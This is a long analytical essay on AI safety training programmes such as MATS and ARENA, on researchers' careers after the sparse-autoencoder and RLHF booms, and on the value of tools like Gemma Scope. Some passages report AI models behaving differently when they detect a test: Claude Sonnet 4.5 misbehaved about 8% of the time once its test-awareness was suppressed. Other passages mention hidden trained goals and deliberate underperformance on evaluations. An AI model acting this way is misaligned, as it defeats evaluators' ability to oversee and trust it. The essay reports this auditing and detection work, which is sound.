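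MATS has since advertised that 80% of its alumni work in the field. In its call for applications to the ninth programme, MATS applied this figure only to alumni who had finished before 2025. On its home page in 2026, MATS gives the figure without a date limit and doesn't explain how it was calculated. This could be the older figure with the date limit left out.

A second survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents, roughly a quarter of the people who had gone through MATS by then. The results appear in *MATS fellow selection*, a set of 31 unsigned analyses dated May 10, 2026, which MATS (2026) seems to have produced to plan its autumn intake. The author probably works for or with MATS, because the analyses draw on application scores and mentors' ratings of individual fellows, which few outsiders could have. An AI may have done much of the work, since a technical note about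 one bug ends with "Saved to project memory", a phrase typical of AI coding assistants.

The written conclusions don't always match the tables. According to the summary, alumni credited MATS with connections and a stronger résumé more often than with better skills. For MATS, the table records 32 mentions of increased research or technical skill, 30 of a stronger résumé, 24 of professional connections and 21 of a reference from a mentor. Skill has the most mentions of any single benefit, although the other three together have more than twice as many. Skills also ranked above credentials in the 2024 survey, where 49% of alumni who had got past a first job interview credited MATS with better skills and 38% with credentials that employers could recognise.

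The employment figures in the 2025 analysis are too doubtful to use. Its table places 87% of respondents from the summer 2025 cohort at leading AI companies, although that cohort had barely finished the programme when the survey went out. It also places all four respondents from the spring 2024 extension at such companies. MATS followed up 18 people from that extension in December 2024 and found no clear case of someone who had aimed to join a leading AI company and succeeded. Some may have moved in the following months, but this can't explain the whole table.

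The publication figures are better because MATS also tracks its fellows' papers, which makes it possible to check whether survey respondents were unusually successful. In the table below, the survey counts come from the published percentages, and the tracked papers come from MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*. Cohorts with numbers ending in .1 are extensions, and a fellow who took part in both phases counts only in the second.

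| Cohort | Survey respondents with a publication | Tracked fellows with a publication |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 6 of 6 | 14 of 26 |
| 5.1 | 4 of 4 | 19 of 25 |
| 6.0 | 7 of 11 | 26 of 42 |
| 6.1 | 10 of 12 | 31 of 33 |
| 7.0 | 7 of 10 | 19 of 27 |
| 7.1 | 15 of 20 | 37 of 46 |
| 8.0 | 6 of 15 | 10 of 21 |
| 8.1 | 6 of 18 | 47 of 75 |
| 9.0 | No data | 12 of 87 |

In the six cohorts from 5.0 to 7.1, which had finished or nearly finished by the time of the survey, 78% of respondents reported a publication, compared with 73% of the tracked fellows. Respondents therefore don't seem much more likely to have published than other fellows, though the real difference may be somewhat larger because the tracker covers several more months of papers.

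Fellows from cohort 9.0 had had about six months to publish, compared with about two years for those from 6.0, so the table is not evidence of a decline in quality. Across the same six cohorts, 84% of extension fellows had a publication, compared with 62% of those who left after the main phase. Extension fellows had more time and support, but they were also the ones who wanted to continue and whom MATS had accepted, so the difference does not establish that the extension makes people publish.

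None of these figures isolates people who worked on SAEs. MATS reports results for all its subjects together, from interpretability to government policy. Even a separate figure for interpretability would include many people who never trained an SAE.

### Would they have got there anyway?

At the end of the five-week ARENA course in 2026, six of the 26 participants had full-time jobs in AI safety due to start within four months. ARENA reports that all six had accepted or received their offers before the course began, so these jobs should not be credited to the course. It also reports that eight of the participants had come from AI safety work or another fellowship.

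People who apply to AI safety training programmes such as MATS already want to work in the field, and the programmes pick the most promising of them, so many would probably do well whatever they were taught. In the 2024 MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend, which suggests that they were strongly committed from the start.

A comparison group would help separate the effect of the training from the effect of choosing good people. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Laura Thomas-Walters (2026), an evaluation specialist, examined 17 programmes, including MATS, ARENA and Anthropic Fellows. None had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. MATS was among the more open programmes, and Thomas-Walters could identify the weaknesses in its evidence partly because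 MATS had published them.

She proposes comparing people who were narrowly accepted with people who narrowly missed out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programme accepts everyone who scores at least 70. The 20 people just above the line are probably about as able as the 20 just below it. If 12 of those above the line and 9 of those below it work in AI safety eighteen months later, the programme may have raised the rate from 45% to 60%. A difference of three people could easily be luck, though, so several programmes would have to combine their data.

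The method works best if scores near the line are mostly noise, and the 2026 analysis of MATS's selection process suggests that they are. Information from the applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. MATS also put about 63 people on a waiting list for its summer 2026 programme, and they would make a natural comparison group. But the result would apply only to people near the line, so it couldn't show how much the programme helps its strongest fellows, who may account for much of its value.

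Kidd replied to Thomas-Walters that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into safety careers faster, and doesn't claim that each of them would otherwise have stayed out. This is a reasonable aim, but the same comparison could test it by measuring how long each group takes to find a first job. Kidd also said that a large funder had examined MATS in detail and kept the results private, and that MATS was preparing its own new impact analysis.

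### From the boom to later work

Subhash Kantamneni is an example of a researcher who learned from one method and then moved to another. He was a lead author of the study that found no consistent advantage for SAE probes over standard classifiers. A year later he was a main author of the paper on natural language autoencoders, which also compress and rebuild activations but don't use an SAE's dictionary of latents.

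Neel Nanda mentored Bloom in the MATS cohort of winter 2023–24. Bloom later mentored a project at another fellowship, LASR, on feature absorption, the fault that Matryoshka training tries to reduce. His team at the UK AI Security Institute has since studied how to detect models that deliberately do badly on evaluations. That safety problem would matter even if nobody had invented SAEs, so his training counts as a lasting output under the strictest test.

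After founding ARENA, McDougall joined Google DeepMind, where he was the first author of the Gemma Scope 2 report. He still writes for the course, and in 2026 he contributed a new chapter on alignment science, gave a talk and helped participants with exercises. After working on circuit-tracer, Hanna helped add Gemma Scope 2 to Neuronpedia.

Three of the best-known early RLHF researchers were already capable when they helped to cause the boom, so their careers are a less useful guide to how it trained people. Paul Christiano led the 2017 paper that introduced the modern form of the method, with Jan Leike and Dario Amodei among his co-authors. Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center and worked on AI safety for the US government. Leike led alignment research at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, whose fellowship he now recommends to applicants. Amodei co-founded Anthropic and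 runs it.

Lambert is a better example of a researcher trained during the boom. He worked on RLHF at Hugging Face when interest in it was highest, then moved to the Allen Institute for AI, where he helped develop RLVR. His work on reward models, preference data and training code carried over directly because the two methods share a training loop.

These careers show that people can move on from a boom, but not how often they do. The researchers here are easy to trace because they wrote papers or code that other people used. Someone who trained SAEs for six months, failed to find a job and went back to ordinary software engineering would be much harder to trace. In the December 2024 follow-up of the MATS extension, three of the 18 people had found no work after five months, and six were doing independent research, which often depends on short grants. One respondent to the 2024 survey had applied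 for safety jobs for years and had begun to doubt whether it was worthwhile.

Estimating a rate would require listing everyone who worked on SAEs or RLHF at a given time, for example everyone who published a paper on either in 2024, and finding out what each person did next. A list based on papers would still miss people who never finished one.

### Skills that transfer

Some of the skills people learned were specific to one method, while others were useful more widely. Knowing how to set an SAE's sparsity penalty doesn't much help someone who no longer trains SAEs, and fewer people now need to tune PPO's critic. But recording activations is part of almost every interpretability method, including linear probes and natural language autoencoders. Someone who has seen a language model exploit a flawed reward model will know to look for the same problem when a program checks the answers.

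Testing a new method against a strong, simple alternative may be the most useful skill researchers learned from the SAE boom. A researcher who has seen a good result disappear against a better baseline, as Kantamneni and Engels did, is less likely to trust the first encouraging result from the next method. Many people published SAE papers without a strong baseline and learned to use one later, from other people's work.

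Employers want skills that are hard to learn from a short project on a small model. The 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders MATS interviewed in late 2025 asked for people who could find their way around a large codebase, work without close supervision and judge which research questions were worth pursuing. Newcomers get little practice at choosing questions during a boom, because everyone already agrees on what to study. One alumnus in the 2024 survey thought they might have improved more as an engineer by staying in their previous job, where the technical problems were harder.

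The 2026 analysis also found that MATS mentors in interpretability put most weight on mathematics and research skills when choosing fellows, while those working on control and oversight looked for software engineering and the ability to work with others. A former SAE researcher who wants to work on control may therefore need to become a better engineer. General programming tests measure this imperfectly. Applicants who did well on MATS's coding test were more likely to get in, but among those admitted, the scores had almost no relation to mentors' ratings. This may be partly because most of the weak programmers had already been turned away.

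AI is changing which skills are worth having. The people MATS interviewed expected to need fewer junior researchers to run experiments within two to five years, and more people who can choose a research direction and check an AI's work. Claude improved an SAE design for Chanin overnight, which suggests that this shift has already begun in SAE research. In 2024, a student might have spent a summer on such work. The cheap, repetitive experiments that were a good way to learn are also easy to automate.

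Experienced people are scarcer. The same employers said they couldn't take on more juniors because they had too few senior researchers to supervise them. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that research programmes will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. People such as Bloom and McDougall, who learned during the boom and now teach others, may therefore matter more than another cohort of beginners. Another is Nina Panickssery, who published a method for steering Llama 2 through its activations after her MATS fellowship in 2023. She joined Anthropic and has mentored several groups of newcomers.

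### Alumni who work on capabilities

People trained as safety researchers may go on to make AI more powerful. In the 2024 MATS survey, one respondent (1.4%) was working or interning on AI capabilities. MATS first reported 7%, then corrected the figure because some of the people counted had answered too late or had finished the programme too recently. Three alumni from the relevant cohorts had chosen that description, but two of them answered too late. Including those two would raise the share to 4.1%, though MATS considers this misleading because it leaves out other people who also answered late.

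Both figures are low, but answers from the people who didn't respond could easily change them. The figures also depend on how alumni see their own jobs. Those on safety teams at large AI companies generally described their work as alignment, and some ticked capabilities as well. The same uncertainty about how to classify jobs affects Anthropic's report that over 35% of its former fellows joined the company full-time to work on safety. The number should be accurate because Anthropic can count its own employees, but the company also develops some of the most capable models.

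In the podcast interview, Kidd said that all safety work is also capabilities work. He gave the example of RLHF, which was meant to make models do what people want, and which thereby made them useful enough to attract far more investment. He was evenly divided on whether RLHF had sped up AI development unnecessarily, and thought that others would soon have developed it anyway.

The problem is greater for people who learned RLHF than for those who learned to use SAEs. Every company that sells a chatbot needs people who can train it on feedback, and the same skills now help to train coding agents. Many people who learned RLHF during the boom probably do this work, but no survey has tracked them. SAE researchers have fewer commercial jobs to move into, and a larger share of them may have stayed in safety research for that reason alone.

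## How much of each boom's value the lasting outputs explain

A method boom can create value in three ways. People use the method directly, as when a company trains an assistant with RLHF and its answers improve. Researchers gain knowledge, including when they find that a method doesn't do what they had hoped. The boom also leaves lasting outputs that people go on using. None of the surveys, impact reports or usage counts from either boom divides its value this way, so any percentage is a judgement. Rough estimates are still possible, and making them shows which assumptions matter.

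The value of a method overlaps with the value of its lasting outputs. An auditor who trains a new SAE to investigate a model's strange answer is using the method directly. If she downloads one from Gemma Scope instead, she relies on both the method and a lasting output. A sensible rule is to credit Gemma Scope with the time and money she saved by not training her own SAE, and to credit the method with whatever she learns about the model.

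A result can also depend on two booms. Movva and colleagues needed both SAEs and old preference datasets to find out what labellers had rewarded. Suppose their study was worth $10,000 and impossible without either. Removing either boom would lose the full $10,000, so adding the two losses counts the study twice. Crediting each boom with $5,000 avoids this. TransformerLens is a simpler case. It existed before the SAE boom, so the boom deserves credit only for the features and maintenance that SAE researchers added.

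### Replacement cost, usage and counterfactual value

Replacement cost is what it would cost to build a tool or dataset again from scratch. It is the easiest figure to estimate because it requires only hours and prices. But it doesn't measure usefulness, since an abandoned library may be just as expensive to rewrite as a popular one.

A usage-based estimate multiplies the number of users by what each of them gains. This accounts for demand, but download counts are a poor guide to the number of users, and few people know how much time a library has saved them.

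Counterfactual value is the value something added beyond what would have happened without it. This is the figure that matters for deciding whether to fund something similar, and the hardest to estimate, because nobody can observe a world without the tool.

Such estimates can be far apart, as a study of open source software shows. *The Value of Open Source Software*, a 2024 Harvard Business School working paper by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, used one dataset of open code inside companies' products and another of open code on companies' websites. According to The Decoder's *Study open source and nearly 3000 developers are the digital foundation*, the paper estimated that rewriting all the widely used packages once would cost $4.15 billion. If every company that used a package had to write its own version, the cost would be $8.8 trillion, more than 2,000 times as much.

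Both figures describe the same software. The first method, usually called the supply side, counts what it costs to write the software once, while the second, the demand side, counts what it would cost if every user had to write it separately. A library that costs $100,000 to write and has 5,000 corporate users is therefore worth $100,000 by the first method and $500 million by the second. The demand-side total is also sensitive to its assumptions. *The supply and demand side economic value of open source software* (irvingwb, 2024) gives a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion.

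The demand-side figure of $8.8 trillion is far above what the world would have lost. Companies could not have paid that much, since the whole world spent about $3.4 trillion on software in 2020. Many would have bought a commercial product, shared the cost with others or done without. The supply-side figure is probably too low, because many companies would have paid something for a replacement. Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*, called the study fundamentally flawed, though helpful in parts, and noted that the Linux Foundation had sponsored it.

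The study also found that about 3,000 programmers created over 93% of the supply-side value. Alignment tools depend on even fewer people. Johnny Lin and David Chanin together built much of Neuronpedia and SAELens.

Somebody would often have built a boom's tools anyway, which usually reduces the value the boom added through them but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose a library saves its users $1 million a year for six years, and an equally good rival would have appeared one year later. The library's counterfactual value is then $1 million instead of $6 million, because users would otherwise have had neither library for only one year.

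The delay would have been longer for some outputs than for others. agarriga credits two separate teams with inventing SAEs in 2023, and their papers came out within weeks of each other, so the method would have arrived at almost the same time without one of the teams. CarperAI, Microsoft and the OpenRLHF developers all started RLHF libraries between late 2022 and late 2023, so another library would have filled TRL's place, though its developers might not have maintained it for more than six years. A dictionary suite is harder to replace, because SAEs for one model don't work on another.

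### What Gemma Scope saved other researchers

Gemma Scope is the best output to try this on, because Lieberum and colleagues published how much computing and storage it took. They did not report costs or staff time, so the prices and working hours below are assumptions.

1. **Operations.** Training GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Gemma Scope took over 20% of that, so at least 6.3 × 10²².
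2. **GPU-hours.** The team used Google's own chips and 32-bit numbers. An A100 GPU can do up to 1.56 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in its nearest fast format. Lieberum and colleagues reached 50.8% of their chips' maximum speed in one example, so assume half the maximum here too. The job then takes about 224,000 GPU-hours, or 26 years on one GPU. Scaling up from the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained gave a similar figure, 22 years.
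3. **Computing cost.** At an assumed $2 an hour, this comes to about $450,000.
4. **Storage.** Keeping 22,000 terabytes of activations at an assumed cloud price of $20 per terabyte per month costs $440,000 a month.
5. **Staff.** The paper has ten authors. Assume three person-years of work, a little under four months each, at $300,000 a year including overheads. That adds $900,000.

The total is about $1.8 million. Storage is surprisingly expensive, with one month costing about as much as all the GPU time. Google presumably pays much less for disks it owns, which helps explain why its team found storing the data so much cheaper than recomputing it. A group paying cloud prices would do better to train a few layers at a time and keep only a tenth of the data on disk. This would mean running the Gemma models about ten times instead of once, adding perhaps a tenth to the GPU time.

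The low estimate below makes that change. It also assumes a single university researcher and a less precise number format, which an A100 processes twice as fast. The high estimate doubles the GPU time to allow for failed and exploratory runs.

| Item | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU time | 123,000 hours at $1.50: $0.18 million | 224,000 hours at $2: $0.45 million | 448,000 hours at $2: $0.90 million |
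| Storage | 2,200 terabytes for three months: $0.13 million | 22,000 terabytes for one month: $0.44 million | 22,000 terabytes for three months: $1.32 million |
| Staff | One person-year at $100,000: $0.10 million | Three person-years at $300,000: $0.90 million | Five person-years at $500,000: $2.50 million |
| Total | $0.4 million | $1.8 million | $4.7 million |

The replacement cost is thus uncertain by a factor of about 12. The number of groups that would have built their own suite is much more uncertain.

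If 200 groups have used Gemma Scope, rebuilding it once for each of them would cost $360 million by the middle estimate. Shallow Review estimates that 50 to 100 researchers work full-time on SAEs. At $300,000 each, they cost $15 million to $30 million a year. Rebuilding the suite 200 times would therefore cost as much as employing all of them for at least 12 years, so the demand-side figure is as unrealistic here as it is for open source software in general.

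Most groups would instead have trained a few SAEs, switched to a model that already had some, or dropped the project. Suppose 100 of them would have trained ten SAEs each. At 12 hours per SAE, the time Korznikov and colleagues needed, each group would have spent $240 on GPUs. Two weeks of a researcher's time would have cost about $11,500. The total saving for the 100 groups is about $1.2 million, nearly all of it staff time.

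The next table adds this $1.2 million to the cost of the full suites that other groups would have built. The last row leaves it out, because in that case every group builds a full suite.

| Full suites other groups would have built | Low cost per suite | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.2 million | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
| 1 | $1.6 million | $3.0 million | $5.9 million |
| 3 | $2.4 million | $6.6 million | $15.3 million |
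| 10 | $5.2 million | $19.2 million | $48.2 million |
| 200 (every user) | $80 million | $360 million | $940 million |

It seems most plausible that one to three other groups would have built a full suite without Gemma Scope. The Fudan team released Llama Scope less than three months after Gemma Scope, and Alibaba followed with Qwen-Scope in 2026, so a few groups had the resources and a reason to build one. At the middle cost estimates, Gemma Scope then saved $3.0 million to $6.6 million. Subtracting what Google spent on it leaves a net saving of $1.2 million to $4.8 million. If nobody else would have built a full suite, Gemma Scope cost about $0.6 million more than it saved.

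Accounting for Llama Scope could lower these figures further. A researcher who needed SAEs for every layer, but didn't mind which model they came from, could have waited for Llama Scope, so Gemma Scope gave that researcher a head start of about three months.

Saved costs also leave out research that would not have happened otherwise. Kantamneni and colleagues ran most of their 113 comparisons on Gemma Scope, and few groups would have trained that many SAEs to test whether they were useful. If the results led ten researchers to leave an unpromising line of work a year earlier, that freed $3 million of staff time, which equals the lower estimate of the total saving. In the three-part split, this benefit counts as knowledge, but Gemma Scope made that knowledge much cheaper to obtain.

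### RLHF: a small share of a large total

Companies still use RLHF and closely related methods to train their main products, and this direct use is worth far more than the libraries and datasets left by the RLHF boom.

If TRL took five engineers six years, at $300,000 a year each, it cost $9 million. The eight preference datasets compared earlier add $8 million at $1 million each, the top of the price range Lambert gives for early preference data. Doubling the total to cover the other libraries, trained reward models and benchmarks gives a replacement cost of $34 million. If RLHF has added more than $3.4 billion to the value of chat assistants, for their developers and users together, the replacement cost of the lasting outputs is less than 1% of that.

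An estimate based on usage gives a larger share. If 10,000 teams each saved a month of an engineer's time, worth $25,000, the total saving would be $250 million. With direct use at $3.4 billion, that would be about 7% of the two combined. The number of teams is a guess, because TRL's downloads don't show how many people use it.

The value of using RLHF directly also depends on what companies would have done without it. They would have trained their assistants on more examples of good answers, so RLHF deserves credit only for the improvement over those assistants. That improvement could be worth much less than the assistants themselves. But lasting outputs would make up half of the total only if the improvement were worth no more than $250 million across the whole industry. This seems very unlikely for a method that OpenAI presented as crucial to ChatGPT and that companies have continued to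 pay for.

These calculations count commercial value, and a critic could object that RLHF software now mostly serves to make models more capable. The projects listed on verl's front page support this. Counting only safety value would exclude coding agents from the direct use and most of verl's users from the lasting outputs. The direct use would then be models that follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. The lasting outputs would still include the preference datasets, reward model benchmarks and researchers who went on to safety work. Both totals would be much smaller, and the lasting outputs' share could rise or fall.

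People who think faster AI progress is dangerous may count some of these outputs as harmful. Percentages of the total value then stop making sense. If direct use were worth 10, knowledge 5 and lasting outputs −5, the total would be 10 and direct use would make up "100%" of it, even though knowledge also contributed. In that case, it is better to list the gains and harms separately.

### How AI companies use SAEs now

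Direct use of SAEs is harder to assess because companies still use them while moving their research elsewhere. The clearest evidence comes from Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Anthropic audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in 2025. On the company's existing alignment tests, the model misbehaved 0% of the time. It had become much better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action whenever it noticed one. Jack Lindsey's team recorded the model's activations on two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real user. They subtracted the difference between the two from the model's activations while it took the tests, which made it less aware that it was being tested. It then misbehaved about 8% of the time.

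Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, presents this as a success for interpretability researchers but not for SAEs, which did no better than the direction from a single pair of prompts. The team still calls SAEs a powerful tool for finding things nobody was looking for. Its examples include a model's internal record of which people and places it has information about, a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model, and signs that a model was planning ahead.

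Anthropic was using SAEs in much this way in 2026. Its June update describes looking for important latents in conversations where a model behaved worryingly. Some of these latents represent general tendencies, such as distress or awareness of being tested. Researchers can then use a latent to monitor other conversations or trace what led to the behaviour.

This is slow, according to the same update, because an SAE analyses one token at a time, so even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of latent activations, many of them about grammar or particular words. A project in Anthropic's fellowship programme averaged the model's activations over a whole conversational turn before training the SAE. In one test, a model wrongly answered that the highest number below 100 without a 9 was 95. The ordinary SAE's strongest latents were about digits and arithmetic, while the new SAE's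 strongest latent was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged both kinds of SAE, it preferred the new latents as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But it identified the right turn out of ten only 74% of the time with the new latents, compared with 95% with the old ones, which often responded to exact phrases. The researchers ran this comparison on Qwen 2.5 7B, so it doesn't show how well the new SAEs work on Claude.

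Anthropic also has a newer method, natural language autoencoders, that does some of the same work. In May 2026, it wrote that it had learned a great deal from SAEs, but that trained researchers had to interpret their output. It had used the newer method in the audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. On 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, the method's descriptions showed signs that a model knew it was being tested, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Researchers also used the descriptions to help find the training data that had made an early version of Opus 4.6 answer some English questions in other languages.

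Anthropic traced the cause of a language problem, while Alibaba's Qwen team dealt with a similar one by suppressing a sparse autoencoder (SAE) latent. Although the approaches differed, the two cases suggest that the methods are alternatives for some of the same tasks.

There is less public evidence about OpenAI. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that the company held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. Altman was particularly interested in the research of Cammarata, who argues for studying neurons directly instead of training SAEs. The report doesn't show whether OpenAI's own researchers still use SAEs.

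Demand for reading models' activations is growing even though SAEs are no longer at the centre of the research. Lindsey says one reason Anthropic changed its priorities is that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss more. This makes software for recording activations more useful, whichever method researchers then apply, and it makes Neuronpedia more useful too.

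This suggests that SAEs have some direct use, but a narrow one. They help investigators form hypotheses, but simpler methods usually work better once the investigators know what to look for. The total value of the SAE boom is therefore much smaller than that of the RLHF boom, and lasting outputs probably make up a larger share of it. Those outputs may even have been worth more than direct use so far. That judgement could be reversed if auditors used an SAE to find even one serious problem before a model's release, provided they would otherwise have missed it.

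### Did researchers put too much into SAEs?

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues at DeepMind wrote that the interpretability community was probably somewhat over-invested in sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They argued that putting so many people on one method made most sense if SAEs might transform the whole of interpretability, which by then looked unlikely. They expected that if SAEs were a major advance, it would be easy to find practical tasks on which they beat simple methods, but the few successes the team knew of were mostly on unusual or artificial tasks.

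They recommended studying the method's basic limits instead of making small improvements to reconstruction, and looking for ways to train SAEs of acceptable quality with much less compute. They didn't conclude that the work was useless or that everyone should stop.

Neel Nanda has also criticised how his team worked. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he said he hadn't learned much in the first half of 2024, when the team was improving its reconstruction scores without knowing whether better scores made SAEs more useful. The team now starts from a goal, such as stopping models from acting differently when they detect a test, and picks a task on current models to measure progress. It tries simple methods first, including prompting and linear probes, and designs new ones only if these fail. Projects that start from curiosity get about two weeks before the researchers look for a practical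 test of their findings.

Trying SAEs in 2023 may have been a good bet even though it didn't pay off as people had hoped, since nobody knew the result in advance. But spending many months without practical tests was an avoidable mistake, because linear probes already existed.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso thinks the reaction against sparse autoencoders (SAEs) has gone too far. He accepts that they explain only about 80% of the variance in a model's activations and that many latents make no sense. But he argues that many others do, and that researchers can use the error nodes in a circuit graph to see when an imperfect SAE has missed something important. He wants to try many engineering improvements, such as using earlier tokens to help decide which latents should be active.

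Garriga-Alonso's case for SAEs rests on what they could become, and it has some support. Claude improved an SAE design overnight on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark he helped create, which suggests that some easy gains remain. But the benchmark uses artificial data, and he says SAEs didn't help at all in his own interpretability research on small recurrent networks. The DeepMind team's judgement is about how many people should work on SAEs now, so the two positions are compatible if a smaller group continues the work.

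Marks, an Anthropic researcher who replied to the DeepMind post, thought the team had drawn too narrow a conclusion. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce a classifier that works better on unfamiliar prompts, so the harmful-intent experiment is weak evidence about whether SAEs find a model's true concepts. In his view, when a method from outside interpretability beats an SAE, researchers should conclude that they need interpretability in general less than they thought. He counted a linear probe as such a method if the researcher uses it only to classify text.

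Marks applied this to his own work. His team had run an audit in which SAEs helped people discover a model's hidden goal, and later found that searching the training data by meaning also worked well. In another project, researchers had used latents to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it guessed people's professions from their biographies. Deleting gendered words also worked well.

A member of the DeepMind team replied that the team changed direction because of several failed applications and known faults in SAEs, not because of one experiment. The gap also counted against SAEs, because a method that had found the right concepts should at least have performed nearly as well as the probe. That reply gives a convincing reason to stop prioritising SAEs, but it doesn't address Marks's point about interpretability as a whole.

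If Marks is right, the knowledge from the SAE boom is more valuable than it looks, because it should affect how much people spend on the whole field. He still sees a use for interpretability where nobody can collect data that isolates the problem. For example, it may be hard to build a dataset that distinguishes a model saying what it believes from one saying what it thinks people believe. Another participant in the discussion doubted that this would come up often, since people could put the same effort into collecting better data.

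His argument only slightly lowers the value of TransformerLens and nnsight, which people can use for linear probes whether or not that counts as interpretability. It lowers the value of released SAEs more, because they are useful only to people who want to look through latents.

Neuron research could reduce the value of released SAEs further. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that neurons are active on few inputs, that people can describe them briefly, and that these descriptions predict when they fire. Cammarata found that ordinary improvements to the architecture of an older image model raised the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer from almost none to 99–100%. If this holds for large language models, better tools for studying neurons could have solved part of the problem that SAEs were meant to solve. Both studies come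 from Goodfire, so confirmation from another group would help.

### Did free tools prolong the boom?

Lasting outputs can also have costs. Once SAEs are free to download and easy to browse, a student has less reason to ask whether another method would work better. A suite like Gemma Scope may have kept researchers on a weak method, and their salaries for that time would count against the money it saved. If it kept 20 people on SAEs for an extra year at $300,000 each, the cost would be $6 million, more than the plausible net saving.

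The dates give some evidence against this. Smith and colleagues used Gemma Scope's SAEs to get their negative results, which they published about eight months after the suite came out. Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on a larger scale. Without a well-made public suite, supporters could have blamed every poor result on badly trained SAEs, and the argument would probably have lasted longer.

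Free tools may still have kept less critical users working with SAEs. Shallow Review's estimate includes people who continued after the main criticisms appeared. Some of them presumably agree with Garriga-Alonso, and others may have stayed because the tools were convenient. Asking researchers why they chose SAEs, and what they would have used without already trained ones, would help separate the two groups.

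### What the researchers would have done instead

Trained researchers may be the most valuable thing the SAE boom left, but they are also the hardest to credit to it. The DeepMind team lists skills that interpretability researchers can bring to other safety problems: working with a model's internals, investigating one strange behaviour in depth, and testing several explanations when nobody knows the right answer. The team says such researchers are best suited to work like the Sonnet 4.5 audit, although the audit's main result was a practical fix, not an explanation of the model.

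People could have learned most of these skills without SAEs. Activation patching and linear probes also teach students to work with a model's internals, and neither requires a large dictionary of latents. The boom deserves credit for the people it drew into the field and for anything they learned faster because so many others were working on the same method, but not for everything they have done since.

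Without the boom, its researchers would also have done other useful work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher's year on SAEs produced results worth $200,000 and skills worth $150,000 in later jobs. If a year on linear probes would have produced $250,000 and $120,000, the SAE year was worth $20,000 less overall, even though its skills were worth $30,000 more. Someone who looked only at successful alumni would miss this loss.

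What would have happened without the boom matters less for judging RLHF, because its direct use is so large, but it could determine whether the SAE boom was worthwhile at all. The best available comparison would be between researchers who entered interpretability through SAEs and those who entered in the same year through probes or circuits, based on what they worked on three years later. Researchers who started in 2024, at the height of the SAE boom, will reach that point in 2027.
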